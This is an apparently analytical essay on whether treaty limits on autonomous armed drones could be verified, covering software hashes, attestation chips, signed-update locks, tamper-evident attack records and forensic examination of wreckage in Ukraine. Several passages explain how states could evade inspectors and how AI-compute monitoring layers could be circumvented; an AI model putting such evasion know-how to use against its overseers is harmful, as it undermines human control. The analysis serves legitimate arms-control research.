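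The biggest weakness is that if the drone's own computer calculates the hash, a program written to deceive inspectors can simply return the expected 64 characters. Inspectors could read the memory with their own equipment, but that would also let them copy the software, which few armies would allow. Even a direct reading would cover only the memory the inspectors had found. A hash also reveals a little information, because a rival that had captured one drone could compute its hash and recognise the same version across the fleet.

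### Reports from a protected chip

Attestation is meant to keep a drone's computer from misreporting its software. A protected part of the drone's hardware computes a hash of the software as it loads and holds a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. To request a report, inspectors send the drone a new random number. The protected hardware combines this number with the hash and signs the result with its key. The inspectors then check the signature. Because the number is new for each request, the host cannot pass off an old report as a current one.

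Engineers already use the method for drones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes it as a defence against malware, altered firmware and supply-chain tampering, and cites a version for swarms of devices. In these uses, the drone's owner wants an honest report and the attacker is an outsider. Under a treaty, the owner may be the one cheating, and it has the chip, laboratories and years in which to extract the key.

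Both sides would therefore have to trust the chip. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that rival states review the design together, that factories be supervised, and that about one finished device in 1,000 be thoroughly tested. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that at least one would be tested is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With only 100, the chance falls to about 10%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such methods, cites an AI auditing scheme whose top level combines attestation, short-notice inspections and destructive hardware tests. The scheme's designers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

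Even a perfect chip can attest only to the software it has loaded. A drone's flight computer could correctly report that it was running the declared version while a separate $50 module, installed between the computer and the camera, chose the targets. Inspectors would still have to open the drone and look for such a module.

Even a truthful report covers only the moment when the chip signs it. The owner can restart the drone with different software a minute later. The next report would reveal the change, but only if inspectors asked for one and the drone answered. Armies would be reluctant to let drones near the front transmit regular reports, because radio signals help an enemy find them. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state could stop reporting, and break its commitments, at any moment. They think the arrangement could still be stable if each side wanted the other's reports and could respond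 in kind if those reports stopped. This is plausible in peacetime, but the arrangement would offer little protection against a surprise attack.

### Reading the code

Only reading the code could directly establish how a drone decides to attack. Ukrainian experts showed with the wreck of the Molniya that this can work, at least on a simple weapon.

How hard a weapon is to check depends on which part of its software inspectors need to understand. A recognition model consists of a huge set of numbers adjusted in training, which even its developers cannot read like ordinary code. Fujimoto and Benz note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that research into what happens inside such models does not yet give evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive. But a counting rule depends on whether a drone can attack without an operator's command,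 not on whether it mistakes buses for tanks. In many designs, a programmer can find the instruction to wait for that command in ordinary code. If a single trained model turned camera images directly into steering, there might be no such instruction.

Altmann thinks armed forces would consider inspections of their control software much too intrusive. Mittelsteadt tries to meet this objection by letting inspectors examine only part of a weapon. The owner would divide the weapon into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed. Inspectors would assume that AI may control the quarantine zones. On a drone that drops bombs, the weapon release would be in a verification zone, while the fuel system could stay closed.

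Inspectors would trace the commands that reach the weapon release. The drone passes if all of them come from a human operator through parts that inspectors have examined. If any can come from a closed part, inspectors cannot rule out that AI controls the release. The designer could put a short program, a "checkpoint", between the closed parts and the examined ones. It would accept target coordinates from a closed navigation computer but block any command to fire. Inspectors would then have to understand only the checkpoint and the path from the operator to the weapon release.

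Mittelsteadt concedes that the parts of existing weapons are probably too closely connected for this, so manufacturers would have to design new weapons with separate zones. The method suits a large aircraft much better than an FPV drone, whose checkpoint would have to be in the fuse. If the operator could arm the fuse at launch, the checkpoint would not show who chose the target.

### The missile that inspectors identified by its neutrons

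Inspectors have solved a similar problem, when a permitted missile's container could have hidden a banned missile. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the single-warhead SS-25, whose range of 10,500 kilometres put it outside the treaty. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases for the SS-25. Both missiles travelled on trucks, the SS-25 in a sealed canister, and American negotiators feared that the canister might contain an SS-20.

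The Moscow Times (2012) describes the SS-25 as slightly larger than the SS-20, so Fujimoto and Benz are not quite right to call the two missiles "externally identical". Because of this difference in size, an SS-20 might have fitted inside an SS-25 canister, and inspectors could see only the canister.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains how the two sides solved the problem by measuring neutrons. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, some of which pass through a canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured the neutrons outside canisters at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark for later inspections. That December the two governments agreed on a procedure in which inspectors at a converted base measured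 each canister from the outside while the host watched.

A missile passed if its reading differed from the benchmark by no more than 50%. If the difference was larger, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random for the host to open, whatever the readings. The detector could distinguish one warhead from three but could not identify the type of missile, so without this safeguard an SS-20 carrying a single warhead might have passed.

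The neutron test was used to answer a narrow question and revealed little else, although it involved the most secret part of the weapon. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a 1989 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, it was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with nuclear components.

Software has no sign as dependable as this. The closest candidate is Van Eck radiation, the faint electromagnetic radiation that electronics give off while running a program. Mittelsteadt proposes fitting a sensor to a weapon after an inspection. The sensor would record the patterns that the weapon's approved software produces and alert inspectors to unfamiliar ones. In research funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, a similar method detected malware in more than 99% of cases.

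Those tests looked for intruders in a system whose owner wanted to find them. Harack and colleagues regard the method as very speculative for weapons, especially if a state is trying to deceive the sensor. Mittelsteadt adds that ageing circuits, nearby power lines and jamming equipment could all change the pattern. The sensor could only detect that something had changed, not identify an algorithm, and a harmless update would also change the pattern.

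A more basic difference from the neutron test is that a warhead gives off neutrons whether or not anyone intends to use it, but a program produces radiation only while it runs. A drone with disabled attack software could therefore give off the same radiation as one with no such software. Data centres present a similar difficulty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts them with nuclear plants, where inspectors can measure uranium enrichment. In a data centre, inspectors would find no physical trace distinguishing a permitted computation from a prohibited one.

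### Checking 18 drones out of 1,000

Inspectors could not check every drone in a large fleet, so they would have to take a sample. Suppose a state has 1,000 drones and has secretly put autonomous attack software on 100 of them. Inspectors choose 18 at random, the number of inspections that New START allowed each year, and always recognise altered software. Each drone they choose has about a 90% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that all 18 are unaltered is about 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, which leaves about an 85% chance of finding at least one altered drone.

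| Altered drones in 1,000 | Chance that 18 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 29 |
| 10 | 17% | 258 |
| 1 | 2% | 950 |

For a treaty on large forces, these would be respectable odds, since ten illegal drones matter much less than 100.

But these odds apply only while the inspectors are there. The result of a warhead inspection stays roughly valid for some time, but a state that can update its drones in a few hours could keep the software off all 1,000 until the inspectors left, then load it on every drone that could run it. The inspectors would find nothing, even if they checked every drone.

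The state could also cheat by deleting the software before an inspection. The 32 hours' warning that New START required would give it time to do so before the inspectors landed. Even visits without warning would help little if the state loaded the software only on the day before an attack. If inspectors came on 18 random days a year, the chance of a visit on that day would be only about 5%.

Mittelsteadt concedes that inspections offer certainty "only" in the very short term, a limit that Harack and colleagues call the "software update problem". Inspections could still catch a careless state, and they would force a careful one to keep the software off its drones for most of the year, even if its crews wanted to practise with it. But a simulator could provide much of that practice.

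### What carries over from data centres

Much of the research on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres, where the prospects for verification are better than for weapons. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data centre computation are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same effort. They think a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a wider system would take one to three years of intense work.

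*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification for data centres. It covers computing that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. The last column of the table applies the paper's methods to armed drones, which are outside its scope.

| Layer | Use in a data centre | Use on an armed drone |
|---|---|---|
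| Security features in AI chips | Record what each chip has run | Possible, but a second computer could bypass the chip |
| Taps on the network | Intercept data passing between chips | Little, since a small drone may have only one processor |
| Sensors for power use and similar signs | Compare the work done with the work declared | Little, since a drone's processor does many legitimate tasks |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Much the same |
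| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Much the same, if armies allow them |
| National intelligence | Look for hidden sites and false declarations | Much the same |

The technical layers depend on the machines staying in one place. Inspectors can add monitoring equipment to a data centre and track its electricity use month after month, but they could not do this for a drone that weighs two kilograms and may fly only once. Checking the data centres that train targeting software would not help much, because a recognition model that runs on a cheap module is probably far too small to need thousands of chips for training.

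The methods that rely on people carry over best to autonomous weapons. A secret update to 1,000 drones involves programmers, technicians and crews, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the most readily available, although their success would depend on how many people knew of the cheating and how loyal they were. Even in data centres, cheaters could probably circumvent the chip features and monitoring devices until researchers had made substantial progress.

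### Locks on updates

Altmann concludes that verifying in advance that an armed uncrewed vehicle cannot attack autonomously is "practically excluded", because armies will not let inspectors read their code and, even if they did, could load a modified version afterwards. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Altmann quotes, likewise called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for technical means to change this.

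Signed updates are the best answer to Altmann's point about modified versions. A protected chip would refuse to start any program that lacked a valid digital signature. If the owner alone held the signing key, this would reassure nobody else. A treaty could instead require two signatures, one from the owner and one from an international body, so that neither could approve a new version alone. If the chip worked as intended, a hash that matched during an inspection would still match a month later, unless the international body had approved a change.

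Harack and colleagues describe stronger versions, all of them speculative for weapons. A drone's chip might need a licence tied to one approved model. Or the hardware and the model might be "mated", so that each would work only with the other. Mating would rule out updates, which they call a major technical and political problem. A rival that controlled the licences might also be able to ground the fleet, though several parties could share the power to issue licences.

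Consumer satellite navigation receivers already enforce a rule of this kind. They have to shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide long-range missiles. But an army would be unlikely to accept a weapon that might shut down in battle. It would also dislike waiting for an international body to sign a software update while the enemy was changing its camouflage every week.

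A narrower lock would be easier to accept. The chip could protect only the short program that requires an operator's command before the weapon fires, much like Mittelsteadt's checkpoint. The army could then change its navigation software and recognition models whenever it liked without giving the drone the ability to fire by itself. The international body would have to review and sign only the protected program, which might rarely need to change.

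The owner could still remove the lock. Aarne and Petrie ask how designers could prevent a state from swapping the restricted chip for an unrestricted one when war came, but they don't answer the question. The swap might be quick for small drones. If replacing the computer took half an hour, ten technicians could convert 900 drones in 45 working hours, and the parts would cost $90,000 at $100 per drone. With the lock, a breakout would take about a week instead of a few hours. A country that made thousands of drones a day could also build new ones without locks.

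The delay could be much longer for a large uncrewed aircraft. Its designers could wire the locked chip into the weapon release and flight controls, so that replacing it would mean rebuilding and retesting part of the aircraft. Inspectors could put seals on the chip and check them at each visit, which would be practical for a fleet of 500. Nobody has shown that such a lock would withstand a state determined to break it, but inspectors could examine a physical object instead of a file that the owner could replace overnight.

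Altmann is therefore probably right about small drones, which are easy to modify and too numerous to inspect. For large aircraft the conclusion looks too strong, because if a lock took weeks to remove, other states would have some warning. Altmann proposes leaving the software alone and having armies keep secure records of each attack, which inspectors could examine later.

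## Checking attacks after they have happened

A treaty could require a human decision for every attack instead of limiting how many autonomous weapons a state owns. Inspectors would then examine records of attacks rather than software. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, concedes that it may be impractical to check for autonomous weapons themselves, but thinks inspectors could confirm that an accountable person decided on each use of force. Gubrud and Altmann sketched a method for this in 2013, and Altmann revised it in 2024.

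### Two records of one attack

Under the scheme, a state registers every remotely operated weapon with a treaty organisation. Engineers install a small recorder at each control station and on each weapon, and inspectors periodically check that the recorders work. Gubrud and Altmann call them "glass boxes", because everyone would know how their hardware and software operate. The detailed evidence goes into separate black boxes, which the state keeps.

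During an attack, the black box at the control station stores the video and other data on the operator's screen, the commands, and a second video of the operator's hands and console. It also stores codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These two people might carry the codes in physical keys, without which the weapon would not work. The record begins just before the operator selects the target and ends shortly after the command to engage it.

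The station's glass box computes a cryptographic hash of this record and stores the hash with the time of the command. Together they form a "use of force identifier", which the station immediately sends over the data link to the weapon's glass box, where a copy is stored. When the weapon's glass box detects the missile launch or gunshot, it stores the time of that event and a hash of the weapon's own data.

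Inspectors download the stored codes when they visit, or the organisation collects them from a national server through a secure channel. Later, the organisation chooses an attack and asks the state for the full record. Altmann expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the information no longer helps an enemy. The organisation then computes the hash of the record and compares it with the code it already holds.

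Someone who broke into the organisation's database could not reconstruct a video from its hash, but could learn from the time stamps how many attacks a state had made and when. Altmann's claim that a break-in would yield no useful intelligence is therefore slightly optimistic.

Suppose two drones each fire a missile and fly home, with these invented times.

| Event | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
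| Operator selects the target | 14:03:22.0 | 14:20:08.0 |
| Operator gives the command to fire | 14:03:31.2 | 14:20:09.1 |
| Drone's glass box detects the launch | 14:03:31.9 | 14:20:05.4 |
| Identifier reaches the drone | 14:03:33.0 | 14:20:11.0 |
| Record supplied six months later matches its hash | Yes | Yes |

Drone A passes because it fired 0.7 seconds after the command and the identifier stored on board shows that it was in contact with that control station. Drone B fails, even though its record is unaltered, because it fired 3.7 seconds before its operator gave the command. Perhaps its software chose the target and the operator approved the attack afterwards. If the state edited its file to change the command time to 14:20:04, the file would no longer match its hash.

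This comparison is only as reliable as the two clocks. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by about a second a day, enough to make drone A appear to have fired before its command. The glass boxes would have to synchronise their clocks before each flight, and the treaty would have to set the largest time difference that inspectors should ignore.

### Drones that destroy themselves

A recorder on an FPV drone would normally blow up with it. For such weapons, Altmann suggests that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This evidence would be weaker, because equipment in one place, under one army's control, would produce both hashes.

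The station would also stop receiving data whenever the link was cut. Suppose a pilot using an Underdog module marks a vehicle 2,000 metres away at 16:00:00, the drone flies at 25 metres per second, and jamming cuts the link ten seconds later. The drone hits something at 16:01:20. The station has good evidence that a person chose a target, but none about the last 70 seconds, when the software could have switched to another vehicle. Altmann acknowledges that somebody still has to devise rules for weapons that destroy themselves. Russia and Ukraine now build such drones by the million, so these rules would cover most attacks.

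### Cost and consent

Altmann calls the extra cost "negligible" compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. Armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks, and hashing software is widely used, so they would only need to add the glass boxes and a way to read them.

This is convincing for a large aircraft, but putting a $50 recorder on each of the 7.3 million small FPV drones that Russia reportedly plans to make in 2026 would cost $365 million. Keeping both hashes at the control station would avoid most of that cost.

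Armies would probably object more to the inspections than to the price. Gubrud and Altmann assume that states would accept visits, monitoring devices and some data sharing if these revealed very little. In return, a state could refute false accusations. For example, whoever operated the Kargu-2 drones in Libya could have answered the United Nations report by producing an operator's command, if there was one. Altmann thinks the main problem is political will, and suggests that states could start before any treaty by depositing their hashes with a trusted intermediary.

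Altmann also admits that researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically. They could test the glass boxes in simulations, but later hardware tests would need governments to cooperate.

### False records and missing ones

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed a record since the glass box sealed it, but the record could have been misleading from the start. For instance, an army might tell its operators to press a button every time the computer proposed a target.

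Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. The treaty could also require the operator to take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to attack it. Inspectors could at least check whether the operator had time to think, since one who approved 400 attacks in an hour spent an average of nine seconds on each. A slower pace would not prove that the operator had exercised any judgement.

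Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds the same limit in office software. Zhao's example is a firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the company. A log can record that a user confirmed an email, but not what the user understood. Zhao would make such approvals harder to abuse by requiring each one to cover a named recipient and a particular attachment. A treaty could likewise accept only commands that identify a particular target, which would rule out a command to attack any truck in a certain wood.

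A state could also fake the evidence. It owns the camera at the control station, so it could send the glass box generated footage of an operator's hands, which the box would seal like any other video. Short-notice visits to control stations would make this riskier but would not rule it out.

Leaving an attack out of the records would be simpler still, since an army could use unregistered drones or disconnect the glass boxes. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes logs in which each entry contains a code computed from earlier entries, so that altering an old entry invalidates all the later ones. This would expose a state that altered its record of an attack, but the log would show no sign of an attack that was never entered.

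Zhao therefore wants a second record that the agent does not write, such as the log of a gateway that all outgoing mail must pass through. War has no such gateway, and the nearest equivalent is the side under attack, which sees many of the explosions and collects some of the wreckage.

Challenge requests would use that evidence. The victim would report the time and place of a strike, and the organisation would look for a matching identifier. If it found none, the suspected attacker would have to explain why. It might deny that the drone was its own, or reply that enemy fire had destroyed the control station and its records. The second explanation would often be true, because drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

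Negotiators would have to decide how many missing records to excuse. If they excused 2%, a state that made 5,000 attacks a day could make 100 of them autonomously without penalty. If they excused none, honest armies would constantly be in violation.

Inspectors could use the register of weapons as a rough check on the attack records. Suppose a state registered 10,000 single-use drones, still has 6,000 and has recorded 3,000 attacks. It would have to account for the other 1,000. Many would have crashed or been shot down, so the gap would not prove cheating, but an unusually large one would give inspectors a reason to ask for more records.

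### When jamming cuts the link

Jamming creates the most serious difficulty because it cuts the link where autonomy is most useful. A permitted attack can then leave the same evidence as a prohibited one. The crew of the Bumblebee near Borysivka chose a building, then lost contact with the drone as it descended. No identifier could have reached the drone after the strike, and none would reach a drone whose crew had deliberately switched off the link and let the software find its own target.

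A treaty could forbid drones to attack once they have lost the link to their operator. This rule would be easy to state, but it would rule out guidance modules such as Underdog, whose purpose is to defeat jamming. Negotiators could instead allow an attack if a command recorded before the link failed had identified the target. Armies would be much more likely to agree to that, although nobody could check what the software did after the link failed. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable would avoid the problem, because radio jamming does not affect the cable, but the cable's length limits how far they can fly.

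### Sampling 1.8 million attacks

The number of attacks is less of an obstacle. A state that made 5,000 a day would make about 1.8 million a year. Each attack's two hashes and two time stamps take up roughly 80 bytes, so a year's records would fit into less than 150 megabytes. The organisation could watch the videos of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks instead of every video.

| Share of records that are false | Number in a year | Chance that 1,000 checks include at least one |
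|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18,250 | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,825 | 63% |
| 0.01% | About 180 | 10% |

Inspectors would still have to recognise false records. They would also sample only attacks that the state had reported, so a larger sample would never reveal unreported attacks. Finding those would require challenge requests. Gubrud proposes inquiries into suspicious events, possibly combined with a quota of routine random checks.

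### Reading the wreckage

Investigators can examine a fallen drone whether or not its owner kept honest records. Kallenborn, whose essay draws on Kallenborn and Plichta's *Sherlock Drone*, argues that arms control has focused on production because nuclear, chemical and biological weapons need special materials, equipment and skills. A simple autonomous weapon needs little more than basic programming, and hobbyists have built paintball turrets that find their own targets. Kallenborn would therefore look for violations during and after combat. Armies that build drones by the million expect to lose most of them, so investigators would have many wrecks to examine.

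| Clue | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No receiver or antenna | No operator controlled the final attack | Fixed coordinates or a fibre-optic cable |
| No specialised AI chip | The drone probably could not select targets | A small recognition program on an ordinary processor |
| Target-recognition code | The drone could search for those objects | An operator chose the target on that flight |
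| Flight log or stored video | The order of events on that flight | Faulty or falsified data |
| Reaction too fast for a person | Software started the manoeuvre | A person had already approved the target |
| More drones than operators could control | Software flew at least some of them | Preset satellite-navigation routes |

Reaction time is hard to use as evidence of whether a person or software directed an attack. People usually need at least a fifth of a second to respond to something they see, and a radio link adds more delay. If a truck comes out from under trees and a drone turns towards it a twentieth of a second later, software almost certainly made the turn. But an observer would need to know exactly when the truck became visible to the drone's camera. The operator might also have marked the truck as a target before it drove under the trees.

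Large groups raise a similar problem, because hundreds of drones can follow preset routes without choosing any targets. Kallenborn thinks changes of behaviour in response to events would be more informative than the size of the group. If one drone destroyed a truck and three others immediately turned away from it towards different vehicles, preset routes would not explain this well. Remote pilots might still coordinate four drones in this way, though not 400.

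Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators know their components less well than those of commercial models. Kallenborn therefore suggests combining forensics with other evidence, such as intercepted orders, training and military doctrine.

### Drones recovered in Ukraine

Examinations published in 2025 and 2026 show how much these clues can establish. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service (HUR or GUR) described the inside of a Russian V2U drone. According to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, its Chinese-made minicomputer used an Nvidia Jetson Orin, and the drone could search for and select targets by itself. But according to both that account and Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, a pilot could also fly it over a mobile phone link.

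The parts therefore did not show how that type of drone had operated on any particular flight. If it had used a Ukrainian mobile network, the network's records might show whether it was connected when it struck. Those records would be close to the independent record that Zhao recommends. The V2Us that Bondar describes lacked the parts for operator control, so they would have left no such records.

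The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records a news report that these drones attacked crowds at a market without a communication channel. An investigator would need to know which version struck before relying on this report. Other recovered weapons are just as ambiguous. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* reports that a Shahed with a camera, an AI module and a radio control system appeared in combat in the same month as the V2U examination.

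Forensics can also show that a weapon is less autonomous than its maker suggests. The Russian company Kronshtadt advertised AI support for its large Orion drone. Ukrainian specialists who took apart recovered Orions found none of the advanced onboard computing that AI functions typically need, and Bondar concludes that the Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with limited automated assistance. This is fairly strong evidence, because a missing computer is harder to explain away than one that might have several uses.

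The wreckage from Zaporizhzhia is the best evidence so far of attacks without an operator. Kramer reports that Ukrainian commanders first suspected the Molniya drones were autonomous because of their hardware, and investigators then confirmed it from the software. Some of the drones had failed to explode, so their computers survived. Nvidia used photographs taken by The New York Times to identify the modules in two of them as Jetson Orins.

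Nvidia could confirm what the hardware was but not what software it had run. Meduza notes that the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Bondar told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The missing antennas and the target-recognition code are stronger evidence about a single attack than the module, which has other uses.

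Ukrainian intelligence also found a Jetson Orin in a Russian S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). A cruise missile might use such a computer only to compare the ground below with stored images. According to Militarnyi, Russia was using these modules in several types of strike weapon by November 2026, so investigators will learn less and less from finding one.

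A treaty organisation would also have to deal with investigators who belong to one side in the war. It could ask them to copy a recovered drone's memory in front of neutral witnesses and deposit a hash of the copy immediately. Any later change to the copy could then be detected, though Russia could still claim that Ukraine had planted the software before the copy was made.

Some attacks leave far less to examine. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a reported Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets by themselves and attacked in what their developers called "Terminator mode". The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone manufacturer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

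The evidence that the autonomous drones killed anyone is indirect. Piloted drones sent to look at the area afterwards found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). The observers inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them.

The report became public only in June 2026, about two years after the test. Under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, inspectors might have noticed much earlier that ten registered drones had disappeared without any recorded attacks. If Ukraine had never registered the drones, the organisation would probably not have learned of the test until Kokhanovskyy spoke.

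### No ceiling and no early warning

Checking attacks afterwards cannot enforce a numerical limit, because records of what weapons have done don't show what a state has in storage. A state could keep 1,000 drones whose attack software was disabled and comply with the treaty for years. The register would give the total number of remotely operated weapons, but not how many could attack autonomously.

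A record of past attacks also would not warn anyone before the first autonomous attack. In peacetime there would be no attacks to examine. If a state then updated 900 drones overnight and launched them the next morning, the organisation might not see the records until the following year. Gubrud and Altmann expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive development and testing that would be hard to conceal. That may still be true of large aircraft, but probably not of small drones.

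The approach therefore depends on deterrence, and its supporters disagree about how strong the deterrent would be. Gubrud argued in 2014 that the risk of exposure should outweigh "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". Kallenborn expects forensics to discourage particularly egregious uses but not to prevent all autonomous attacks. Kallenborn's more modest claim looks right, since Russia has continued testing such weapons in combat even though Ukraine publishes what it finds in the wreckage. A government that feared losing a war would probably worry even less about an inquiry due months later.

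## Deciding how much checking is enough

No inspection system could find every altered drone, and governments never held nuclear treaties to that standard. The usual American test, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, is whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. A government applying this test must estimate how large a violation has to be before it matters, its chances of finding one that large, and how long it would need to respond.

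### Finding a violation in time

American officials have accepted considerable uncertainty under this test. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that when the Senate considered START I, intelligence agencies had less than high confidence that they could monitor how many re-entry vehicles some missiles actually carried. The administration still called the treaty as a whole effectively verifiable, in large part because officials thought Russia was neither able nor inclined to cheat.

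The case for New START relied more on the American ability to respond. In 2010 Robert Gates, then defense secretary, wrote that Russia would not be able to achieve "militarily significant cheating" under the treaty, according to Associated Press (2010). Washington could have answered a violation by putting submarines and bombers on higher alert and arming them with extra warheads, according to a version of the story carried by Fox News (2015). American submarines at sea would still have been able to retaliate even if Russia had added several hundred warheads.

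Whether a violation is large enough to matter also depends on the treaty's limit. One of the Heritage Foundation's arguments against New START was that verification becomes more important as warhead numbers fall. A hidden stock of 100 warheads would have been 1.7% of START I's limit of 6,000 but 6.5% of New START's limit of 1,550. Likewise, a secret force of 1,000 drones would hardly matter beside a legal force of a million, but it would triple a legal force of 500.

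The standard has also changed between US administrations. In the 1970s the United States asked for "adequate" verification. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the Reagan administration replaced this with "effective" verification, which put more emphasis on on-site inspection.

### Stored warheads and stored software

Under New START, both sides kept warheads in storage that they could load back onto missiles and bombers, a step specialists call uploading. The table compares uploading with breakout by software. The times and numbers for American nuclear forces come from the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, and those for drones come from the worked example of an arsenal of 1,000. The table lists only signs that an outside observer could reasonably hope to see.

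| Step | Time needed | Visible signs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load stored weapons on bombers | Days or weeks for those kept at bomber bases | Activity at weapon stores and on runways | Up to 800 weapons |
| Add warheads to submarine missiles | Many months | Submarines returning to port in turn | Realistically 400 to 500 warheads |
| Put missiles back in 50 empty silos | Probably several years | Work at each silo | 50 missiles |
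| Load attack software on every drone that can run it | Hours | Possibly none | 700 more autonomous drones |
| Replace locked chips in the same drones | About a week | Orders for parts, busy workshops | The same |

Bombers are the closest nuclear parallel to drones, because crews could load them fairly quickly. The two governments tolerated this large potential breakout because bombers are poorly suited to a surprise attack and the other side could still have retaliated. A rapid breakout can therefore pass the test if it gives the cheater little advantage.

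For drones, the gain is harder to judge because an update adds no weapons. It lets a state use more of its drones at once and keep attacking when the enemy jams its radio links. Suppose the state has 100 control stations, each flying one drone at a time, and its pilots hit their targets 70% of the time. A first wave under remote control would score 70 hits. If the state updated 900 drones and the software hit the right target only 30% of the time, the first wave would score 270. That is almost four times as many hits, and jamming would widen the difference.

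An extra 200 hits in one night could matter a great deal to a brigade holding a border, or to an air force with its aircraft parked in the open, but they would not threaten a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Drone violations are therefore more likely to be significant in a local war between neighbours than in the overall balance between large powers.

The victim could respond as fast as the violator acted, by loading attack software on its own drones within hours, but only if it had already written and tested that software. Each government would therefore keep such software ready in case the other cheated, and would know that its rival was doing the same. This might preserve the balance between them, but the treaty would limit very little.

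Large uncrewed aircraft come much closer to passing, provided that removing a lock from their weapon release really would take weeks.

### Would a large violation leave traces?

Supporters of limits can reply that no sensible general would send 900 drones into battle with software that had never been tried in a practice attack. Practice requires ranges, crews and dummy targets, and the people involved may talk about it. American policy gives this view some support, since it requires further testing whenever a revision changes how an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon operates, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the 2021 report by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

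The number of people who know about a secret programme greatly affects the chance that it is exposed. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 63% if 1,000 people know and about 5% if 50 know. Hiding thousands of extra tanks would require many crews and mechanics, but hiding attack software might require only a small group of programmers, whether the state planned to update 100 drones or 100,000. The drone crews would learn of the change only on the night of the update, so a larger software violation does not necessarily leave more traces beforehand.

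Combat experience weakens the argument further. An army that uses remotely operated drones can run recognition software in the background while its pilots choose the targets, and record where the software would have chosen differently. At 5,000 attacks a day, it would collect 35,000 comparisons in a week. None of these attacks would break a limit on drones that select their own targets, although a treaty that counted installed software would count the drones. Russia and Ukraine could test software this way without building dummy targets.

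Some governments would also accept less testing. NSCAI wrote that Russia had a history of deploying risky, under-tested weapons and had sent poorly performing uncrewed ground vehicles into combat in Syria. It also expected competition to pressure states to field untested algorithms quickly.

Simulation can replace some live practice, as Helsing's work on its AI fighter pilot suggests, but it can probably replace less when software has to recognise camouflaged vehicles. Without new battlefield images, a recognition model that worked in 2026 might perform badly in 2029. A country that had been at peace for years would therefore find it harder to keep a secret capability ready than a country at war would. The case for visible testing remains fairly strong for large aircraft that have to manoeuvre together and fire missiles, but it is weak for small drones used by an army with recent combat experience.

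### Why governments refuse access

More inspections would improve the odds of finding a violation, but governments often don't agree to as many as they need. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle is what else inspectors learn. A visit that proves a base contains no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. A workable agreement needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the deal.

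They express this in a model of two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. If we ignore the discounting of future benefits, the first state will not cheat secretly as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects the attempt. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is how much better off a successful cheater would be than a punished one, and k is the cost of trying. The cheater loses the reward if monitors catch it, or if it succeeds and its new weapons become known.

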